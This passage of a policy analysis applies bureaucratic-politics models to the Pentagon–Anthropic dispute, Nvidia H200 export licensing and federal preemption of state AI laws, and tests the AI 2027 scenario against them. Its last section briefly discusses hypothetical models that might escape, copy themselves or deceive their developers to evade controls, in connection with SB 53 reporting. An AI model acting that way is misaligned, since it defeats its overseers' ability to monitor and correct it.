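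"For now" suggests that whoever withdrew the instruction expected the removal to resume. According to the legal note Mondaq published after the September ruling, the Pentagon's deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic was 30 September, but contractors had no duty to remove anything until a contracting officer told them to in writing. So even after the Pentagon won in the D.C. Circuit, the policy would reach suppliers through many separate officials and contracts.

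### What a single actor would have done

If the government were a unitary actor and believed Michael's memo, it would have removed Anthropic's models from its most sensitive systems first, and it would probably not have installed a new one at the NSA. If it instead believed it needed Mythos, it would have had little reason to threaten every contractor that did business with Anthropic.

In a more careful version of the unitary model, the government could reject Claude for weapons because Anthropic's terms obstructed that use, yet accept Mythos for computer security, where the terms were not an obstacle. Michael has explained it roughly this way. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as telling CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. In November he said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities"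 or for the work that Anthropic refused to do.

This version explains much of the government's position by autumn, but it doesn't fit the government's initial actions well. Trump's order covered every agency, including ones with no military role, and Hegseth's boycott covered business unrelated to the military. If officials had wanted to exclude Claude only from weapons work, they could have written that policy in February. They distinguished between uses after Mythos appeared and a court had suspended the wider ban.

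The rational actor model is more useful for explaining the original threat. The Pentagon buys AI from several companies and does not want any of them to set conditions, so punishing one publicly might discourage the others. Lin similarly found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. She considered this unlawful, but it could still be a rational strategy. In the D.C. Circuit's account, Hegseth also had a clear purpose, which was to avoid relying on a product that might not do what he needed.

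Bureaucratic politics better explains what happened after March. The NSA's job is to break into networks and protect them, and its officials defended a tool that helped them do that. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, and Lutnick spoke warmly of Anthropic after sharing a stage with one of its founders. Michael had a personal stake in the Pentagon's position because he had spent months negotiating for it and had written a memo supporting it.

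However, Halperin's rule about where officials sit does not predict a single Pentagon view, because the NSA and Michael's office are both in the Pentagon. The rule also cannot explain why Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat on 2 March but said a deal was close on 4 March, since he held the same office on both days.

The designation fits the organizational model poorly. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead. He said a reorganization had given his office responsibility for AI risks. He finished the assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The department departed from its routine almost immediately to produce a memo supporting the secretary's order, but removing Anthropic from weapons software took much longer because it required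 work from many people outside the secretary's office.

Trump could have ended the public contradiction in September by telling Hegseth to withdraw the designation or telling Lutnick to stop implying that the quarrel was over. The designation stayed, and government lawyers were still defending it in November. Perhaps he was content with a partial ban or was not paying much attention to it. Either way, a president who can impose one position on his officials does not always do so, and a scenario that gives him a view on every question will overstate how united they are.

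### Whether the mixed signals were a bargaining tactic

The government may have been less divided than it appeared. Negotiators often threaten and reassure the other side at the same time. If Hegseth's threats frightened Anthropic while friendlier officials offered it a way out, the government could have been using both to get better terms.

The events of late February and early March fit this explanation fairly well. Hegseth set a deadline and described two punishments, and Michael was still exchanging contract language with Amodei after the designation. The government's lawyers cited the continued talks to show that the dispute was about a contract rather than speech. Lin interpreted the same emails in two ways. She described "two separate courses of action" within the government, which suggests that it was divided. But she also thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made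 a deal after punishing Anthropic in public, and that would suggest they were following a plan.

Several kinds of evidence could distinguish a tactic from a real division:

- Messages among the officials. A tactic needs some coordination, so there should be instructions or meetings in which Hegseth, Michael and the White House agreed on who would say what.
- Demands attached to the friendly signals. If the Air Force's reversal was a concession, somebody should have asked Anthropic for something in return, or withdrawn the concession when it refused.
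- Arguments out of Anthropic's hearing. Officials who are only pretending to disagree have no reason to keep doing so in private.
- Costs to the government. A planned signal should put more pressure on Anthropic than on the Pentagon's own contractors.

The evidence from the summer mostly suggests that the government was divided. The NSA's officials seem to have argued inside the government for keeping Mythos, and they had operational reasons to want it. Nobody has reported that the Air Force's reversal or Lutnick's remarks came with a demand. The letter pressured Anthropic by threatening its customers, but it also confused companies that build American weapons, and withdrawing it made the next deadline less believable.

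Michael repeated the Pentagon's position on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Steve Bannon, a Trump ally outside the government, complained about the timing and said the administration had to "tighten up" its messaging. The remarks thus looked uncoordinated to a sympathetic observer, though Bannon may not have known what officials had agreed among themselves. The Air Force's file on the July letter would be better evidence if it records who asked for the reversal and whether anyone had spoken to Anthropic first.

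## How a presidential decision to sell AI chips to China was carried out

In *AI 2027*, White House officials worried about China "strengthen chip export restrictions", but the story does not explain how. A president who wants to change these restrictions needs the Commerce Department to write rules and issue licences, usually after other departments have reviewed them. If he is loosening the restrictions, the chipmaker also has to sell the chips and the Chinese government has to let them in. Between April 2025 and December 2026, the Trump administration changed course several times on two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200. Congressional documents and company accounts now show fairly well how much of each decision took effect.

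### From the H20 to the H200

| Date | Decision | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Commerce Department |
| July 2025 | Some Chinese buyers may have the H20 | Commerce Department |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD will pay the government 15 percent of the proceeds | The Trump administration, with the companies |
| 8 December 2025 | Approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 | President Trump |
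| 13 January 2026 | Officials will judge H200 applications case by case | Commerce Department |
| By 11 May 2026 | Chinese customers may buy 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD | Commerce Department, after review by other departments |
| August 2026 | The first H200s may enter mainland China under import licences | Chinese government |
| 16 November 2026 | New limits apply to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Commerce Department |
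| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia announces that it has stopped shipping the H200 to China | Nvidia |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, making it weak enough to stay within earlier US limits. The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped the sales. The government began issuing licences in July, but at the end of August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the 15 percent payment, according to Fortune (2025). She thought H20 sales might reach as much as $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, but they came to about $50 million. Nvidia attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and Chinese competition, according to VectorShift's summary of the November earnings call.

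The H200 is a much more powerful chip from 2023. Five weeks after Trump announced that China could buy it, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences within the Commerce Department, put the decision into a rule, described in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse an application. Now they would consider each one on its merits if the seller met certain conditions, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists. Sales to China could not exceed half of what the company sold to American customers for domestic use, or take production capacity away from those customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips.

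The government's share had risen to 25 percent, and officials now collected it as a tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the 15 percent payment never became a regulation. The Constitution does allow taxes on imports, so the H200s, which a Taiwanese company manufactures for Nvidia, had to pass through the United States on their way to China. This fits Allison's organizational process model well, because the president wanted a share of the revenue and customs officers already had a procedure for collecting tariffs.

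### How an application becomes a licence

A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), stating the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. An executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995 sets out the next steps. BIS has nine days to refer the application to the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and if one does not answer, BIS may assume it has no objection. Time spent on some tasks, such as checking a buyer, does not count toward these limits.

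If the departments disagree, the application goes to a committee. Its chair, who comes from Commerce, decides after considering the other departments' views. A department that still objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the president. The assistant secretaries and the board each decide by majority vote.

These rules give Commerce an advantage. The other departments can object, but then a more senior official has to spend time on an appeal, and the final appeal goes to the president. In the H200 case, the president had already announced that he wanted the sales.

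Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, reportedly used this advantage. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information in which three people describe him pressing staff to speed up approvals. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve a sale despite other departments' objections. The sources are anonymous, and the procedure allows Commerce to overrule objections, so doing so is not necessarily improper. But it means the approvals do not show that all four departments agreed.

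The conditions also took negotiation. *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), a Semafor report reposted by Freedom Bunker, describes a January 2026 call between Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and more than a dozen officials who were drafting the conditions. Teter said he was in a meeting with Trump about the issue and told the officials, "He wants this to go fast." They wanted Nvidia to know who its buyers' cloud customers were, and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the cloud-customer rule a deal-killer, and Nvidia wanted the vetting threshold raised to tens of thousands of chips. BIS replied that it routinely discusses conditions with companies, and that all four departments sign off on the final version.

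According to a House committee's summary of Teter's testimony, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), Commerce sent Nvidia its proposed conditions, and Nvidia collected edits from the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance. Kessler then asked Teter to present the two companies' views to the American agencies. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. The officials carrying out Trump's decision were learning what he wanted partly from Nvidia, which would profit from the decision.

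In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found poor coordination among the export control agencies and unnecessary delays in licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. The H200 licences show a similar lack of coordination. Tencent, which makes the messaging app WeChat, received permission to buy 150,000 chips, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. The list does not legally prevent exports, but the Pentagon also helped review the licences, so it either did not object to Tencent or objected without success.

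### How many chips China received

On 24 February 2026, eleven weeks after Trump's announcement, Commerce's head of export enforcement told a House committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China under the new policy (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May, about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the chips, but Nvidia had not delivered any to them (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). On 14 July, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

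The best figures on licences come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), published on 19 November. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese customers, and by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26 percent. Commerce was selective about quantities for at least one buyer. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and got permission for 75,000, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Commerce seems to have been less careful about some of the buyers. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarizes a *New York Times* account in which reporters went to the listed address of one approved company, New Matrix, and found an empty building.

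In August, Nvidia told investors that it was assuming no data centre sales to China in the coming quarter. It later reported selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation there in the three months to 25 October, about 2.2 percent of its data centre revenue. In the previous quarter, such sales had made up less than 1 percent, which would be under $1 billion.

Nvidia has not said how many chips this was, but prices allow a rough estimate. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, gives a price of about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s on China's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was about $37,500 per chip, including its share of the server. If Nvidia charged that much, sales of $3.4 billion over the two quarters would be about 90,000 chips, roughly a tenth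 of what BIS had approved by May. Even at $20,000 per chip, the total would be 170,000.

According to two unnamed people cited in the same Reuters report, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, since $3.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is less than $6,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, some may have come through other sellers, or the two people may have been wrong.

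### Beijing's refusals and Nvidia's terms

The Chinese government seems to have caused most of the shortfall after May. In December 2025, days into the H200 policy, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was already saying that China was rejecting the chip in favour of its own. The Chinese government approved the first imports in August, case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the chips the US allowed each buyer had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, but the Chinese government was still withholding approval for large-scale imports because it did not want its industry to depend on American technology.

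Chinese companies wanted more chips than this. Alibaba applied for 950,000, and the unofficial price tripled. So the 25 percent tariff probably did not deter many buyers, though Nvidia's objections to the licence conditions may have slowed the negotiations. An Nvidia spokesperson said the review and licensing process took more than half a year. Nvidia has an incentive to blame Washington, but its claim is consistent with the dates.

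Nvidia's own decision to stop shipping came too late to explain the low figures in July. Kress announced it on 17 November without giving a reason. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. American investigators suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators. Nvidia also had less business to lose, because China had already largely refused to accept the chips, as Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise pointed out, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

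Washington's internal divisions are a better explanation for the delay in the months before May. *The H200 Paradox* (Crosley, 2026), a post on a computing contractor's blog, says the State Department held up 400,000 chips that Commerce had cleared by February, but the post is weak evidence by itself. Even if every American official had signed immediately, Beijing might well have kept the chips out until August. American licences for the H20 in July 2025 led to almost no sales, which offers some support for this.

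### What prosecutors and Congress did meanwhile

On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced that China could buy the H200, federal prosecutors in Houston said they had broken up a network that had smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty, and investigators had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. A single actor could consistently allow the sales and prosecute the smugglers, because a government that wants to choose the buyers and collect 25 percent has good reason to punish people who avoid its licences.

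The Megaspeed investigation is harder to fit into one policy, because the Commerce agents working on it kept to their own rules while Kessler, the head of their bureau, was helping Nvidia. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. In the late summer of 2025, Kessler gave Teter permission to contact the agents, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation. The Justice Department soon took over the case, and some officials there worried that Kessler's contact with Nvidia had tainted it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Freedom Bunker. Commerce says Kessler never ordered anyone to give Nvidia information, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

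Members of both parties in Congress opposed the sales. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025. The bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries, much as the government does with arms sales, and would give legislators 30 days to respond (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025)). Mast's committee approved it 42 to 2 in January, Roll Call (2026) reported. By July the Senate Armed Services Committee had added it to the annual defence bill, according to the trade site Forkast.

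The bill would help Congress less than these votes suggest, because to block a licence both chambers would have to pass a joint resolution and probably override a presidential veto. The requirement to notify Congress might matter more, because officials would have to defend each sale in public while it could still be stopped.

Congress already had some power of this kind, because a committee that receives confidential export applications can legally publish them if it finds that secrecy is against the national interest (Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*). Kessler had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications by July, and Mast published detailed licence data in November. In early December, the House chairmen were still asking Congress to pass an export control law before the end of the year (EconoTimes' *House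 Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026)).

### The order to tighten the controls

Trump also reportedly decided in May, in August and on 5 November 2026 to act against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Scoop*, an Axios report based on six unnamed sources (Caputo and Curi 2026), says that Lutnick and Kessler resisted each time. These cases are much closer to the one that *AI 2027* describes, because the president was restricting exports and did not need China's cooperation.

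On 5 November Bessent, Hegseth, the secretary of state Marco Rubio and the trade representative Jamieson Greer met Lutnick in the Situation Room. The others agreed with Bessent that Commerce should impose controls, particularly on Megaspeed. Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, so they went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls, while Lutnick warned of a trade war. "Let's get it done," Trump said. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". Six days later, Commerce had not acted.

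Bessent's department does not review export licences and cannot write export rules. Rubio's and Hegseth's departments review licences but could not write the rule either. All three therefore had to persuade Trump and then wait for the one cabinet member who disagreed with them to write it. Kennedy similarly depended on the Air Force for his bombing options, though the Air Force did not object to bombing Cuba.

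The story may be unfair to Lutnick. The sources had heard the discussions or been briefed on them, and some may have come from the side that wanted the controls. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. One official said Lutnick had met Trump privately to change the president's mind. If he succeeded in May or August, Trump had dropped his decision without telling his other advisers, and Commerce was not defying it.

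Commerce announced new restrictions on 16 November. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*, they cover advanced chips going to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power, the business Megaspeed is in. Rules of this scope are hard to write in eleven days, so Commerce staff had probably drafted some of them earlier. Trump's third approval may have forced the department to publish them, but by then Axios had reported the delay and Huang had resigned, and either could have had the same effect.

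Four days later, Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and opposed further limits on older Nvidia chips (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). He had wanted to act against diversion without ending the H200 policy, so the dispute was about something narrower than whether to trade with China.

### How much routine explains

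The organizational process model explains the form of the H200 policy quite well. Officials carried out the president's announcement using procedures they already had, including licence applications, departmental reviews and tariffs. The model also explains part of the five-month gap between the announcement and the May licence figures, since four departments had to agree on new conditions and check unfamiliar buyers. But these delays probably account for only a small part of the missing sales, because Beijing was not ready to accept the chips when the licences arrived.

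The model is less useful for explaining why the same bureau carried out one decision faster than the other. BIS issued a rule allowing H200 sales five weeks after Trump announced them, and its head reportedly pushed staff to approve applications faster. New restrictions came about six months after Trump first approved action against diversion. Slow procedures alone would not explain this difference.

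Bureaucratic politics explains this better. Commerce promotes American exports, and Lutnick thought the controls would start a trade war. He could delay a rule that only his department could write, though he had little power to make China buy chips that the president wanted to sell.

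## States, Congress and the attempt to override state AI laws

Footnote 48 of *AI 2027* lists preempting state legislation among the ways the White House can help OpenBrain. President Trump has tried to do this for the real AI industry since 2025. It is harder than getting the Commerce Department to issue a rule, because state legislators and governors do not work for him. By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws, and no court had struck down a state AI law at the Justice Department's request.

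### Two failures in Congress

The first attempt was in the 2025 tax and spending bill. The version the House passed in May would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. It passed by 215 votes to 214. The bill was going through reconciliation, a budget procedure in which the Senate needs only a simple majority, so Democrats could not block it with a filibuster.

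Republican senators objected too, and the ban's supporters kept weakening it to win them over. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, a set of commentaries from a legal research institute, the supporters renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and cut it to five years. They also exempted "generally applicable" laws, roughly those that don't single out AI, and tied the pause to new federal broadband money. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

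The tally exaggerates the opposition, since some of the 99 would probably have supported a different version. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort, voted for removal after a compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, collapsed. Still, the supporters evidently could not find a majority for any text they tried, although Republicans held 53 seats.

House Republican leaders tried again in November, using the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) dates the first reports to 17 November and Trump's social media post in support to the next day. Unlike a reconciliation bill, this bill could be filibustered, so preemption needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven Democrats. LawAI thought Republicans would have to offer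 federal safety rules in exchange for their votes. Congress again declined to enact the ban (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026).

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said in 2026 that many Republican senators worried about "trampling state's rights" despite the president's support, according to AlterNet's *Trump targets 'wrong villain'* (2026).

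In Tsebelis's terms, the Senate was a veto player that preferred the status quo. But the status quo kept changing, because the states could pass their own laws while Congress did nothing. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). LawAI considers most such laws not really burdensome for AI developers, so the totals are a better measure of how active the states are than of how tightly they regulate.

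### What an executive order can do

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sought to override state AI laws after Congress had refused to. An executive order directs federal officials and cannot displace a state law by itself. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but does not mention presidential orders. An order can override a state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and no statute gave him one over state AI rules. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) points to a footnote in OpenAI's March submission to the White House acknowledging that preemption would require an act of Congress.

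The order directed several agencies to use their existing powers. The attorney general had to create a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to list "onerous" state laws. S&P Global expected the list to guide the lawsuits and determine which states lost access to billions of dollars in broadband funding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain how its own statute might override state laws. White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress.

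A federal agency's rules can override state law only on subjects where Congress has given the agency authority. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is wrong, a policy statement only announces how an agency interprets the law, and a judge can disagree. The proposed statement is also limited to conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, and Congress has not created a general one for AI safety.

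Grant conditions have a similar weakness. Officials can attach conditions to federal money only where Congress has allowed it, and the Senate had struck out a link between broadband money and state AI laws five months before the administration tried to create one through the order. In November 2026 a federal judge in Rhode Island permanently barred the administration from making public safety grants depend on help with immigration enforcement, as Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement* reports. That ruling does not decide the broadband question, but states would certainly cite it. Even if courts upheld the broadband conditions, a state could keep its AI law by giving up the money.

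### Lawsuits and a letter

The attorney general, Pam Bondi, created the task force on 9 January 2026. Her memo, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026), gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that were inconsistent with Trump's policy. To get a state law struck down, the government's lawyers still have to show that it violates the Constitution or a federal statute, because inconsistency with the president's policy is not a legal ground for doing so.

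Their first target was Colorado's 2024 law on AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, objected to an exemption for systems designed to increase diversity. This argument would not help much against a law requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

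Three days after the government joined, the court suspended the deadlines at both sides' request. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker replacement, so no judge ruled on the original.

The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, but it had chosen a law that the state's governor already doubted, and the lawsuit probably hastened a retreat that had already begun. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the law in 2024, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The joint request to the court also mentioned that legislators might soon amend it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

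Minnesota kept its ban on AI tools that turn photographs of real people into nude or sexual images, which carries penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously and the House with one vote against, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI sued in July on free speech grounds and that the Justice Department filed in its support. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling did not address whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, so the administration could still win.

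A successful lawsuit can also leave the law in force for everyone else. In September a judge in Montana suspended a ban on deceptive AI images of election candidates only for the former legislator and political committee who sued. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that she cited a recent Supreme Court decision restricting broader injunctions. An AI company that won this way would be exempt from only that one state law, and its competitors would have to bring their own cases.

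The administration had more success in Utah, where it used no legal power. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

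This is the best evidence for footnote 48. A president can discourage his own party's state legislators from passing a law, which is easier than removing one later. But the success may not last. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he told a panel in December that he would bring the bill back (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

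### Laws the states passed anyway

Six months after Trump's order, states were regulating AI more, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The state laws most relevant to AI 2027 apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. California's SB 813 deals with independent organizations that assess AI safety. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after Trump's order. It requires similar disclosures and incident reports from 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

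The large developers all want customers in these three states, so the states' reporting rules work as a "de facto national standard", in the words of Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). This weakens the industry's complaint about a patchwork of conflicting rules, at least for frontier safety. The complaint is stronger on other subjects. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that counted the state bills, told the December panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they would need to do it.

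The White House would also have to overcome state prosecutors who rely on older laws. On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Consumer protection laws apply to every industry, so the 2025 moratorium's exemption for generally applicable laws might well have preserved these cases, but LawAI warns that nobody knows how courts would interpret that phrase.

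Texas used a different kind of power when its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. The pause limited the construction of AI infrastructure, although the president, also a Republican, wanted more of it. Most of Texas also has its own electricity grid, largely outside the federal energy regulator's authority, so the federal government has less influence over grid connections there than in other states.

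Trump's campaign against state AI laws was never likely to affect a decision like this one. His December order asked for a bill that would leave certain subjects to the states, including most regulation of data centre infrastructure. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* discusses these exceptions. A state can therefore slow an AI company down without passing an AI law.

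### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Republicans had held the Senate 53 to 47 and the House by a narrow margin. As of 1 December, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, including Texas, where Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott.

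Democrats will choose the committee chairs when the new majorities take over in January 2027. Chairs decide which bills get a hearing and can usually issue subpoenas. In AI 2027, Congress sends its first subpoenas about OpenBrain in October 2027, nine months after the real opposition will gain this power. Robert Garcia, the expected chair of the House Oversight Committee, responded to the result with "LAWYER UP", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Democrats have promised to examine AI companies and chip exports, among many other things.

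Congressional Democrats do not agree on which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House committee on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, which fits Halperin's rule about officials and their offices. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not stated a position.

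Preemption in the form Trump wants now looks less likely. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. The freeze was opposed by 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia.

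Their formal bill of July, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the bill could still have given the industry much of what it wanted. On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an outline that replaced this clause with a federal minimum, which would let states keep or pass stricter laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

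Trump can veto any such bill, and shortly before the vote he predicted he would become "Mr. Veto". Overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so even if all Democrats voted together, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. But Trump cannot pass a broad preemption law without Democratic votes. Unless the two sides make a deal, the states remain free to legislate. Democrats also won attorney general offices in five more states.

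### Whether state laws matter in a fast scenario

Defenders of AI 2027 can reasonably reply that the scenario's decisive events happen within a year. If most state laws take effect slowly and few of them regulate a company's internal development, OpenBrain can ignore them, so the White House doesn't need to override them.

The first part of the reply fits some laws better than others. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, after OpenBrain's oversight committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. But SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, when OpenBrain has Agent-2.

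The second part is mostly wrong about SB 53. Many of the law's disclosure duties apply only when a company releases a model, and OpenBrain keeps its best ones private. But a large developer must assess and manage catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. It must send a summary of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

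OpenBrain works from an office in San Francisco. In January 2027 its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself. If the company counted this as an assessment of catastrophic risk, California officials could receive a summary by about April. In the story, no California official is in the small group that knows about the model.

The law also gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The evidence against Agent-4 in September is close to what this rule describes, although OpenBrain's lawyers could argue that it was too circumstantial to report. If OpenBrain did report it, the state would learn of the problem by mid-October at the latest, around the time a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*.

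Knowing about Agent-4 would not let California stop it. SB 53 does not authorize the state to halt training, and its penalties reach only $1 million per violation, which OpenBrain could easily pay. The company also works for the Pentagon, so federal officials might classify the findings and keep them from the state. Classification would be a quicker way for the White House to help OpenBrain than preemption, and it would not require Congress to act.

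The reply is therefore right about the power to stop OpenBrain, but not about information. A state official who had read the reports could warn the public, or members of Congress who now control committees, months before the story's whistleblower does. It is unclear whether anyone would act on the warning.

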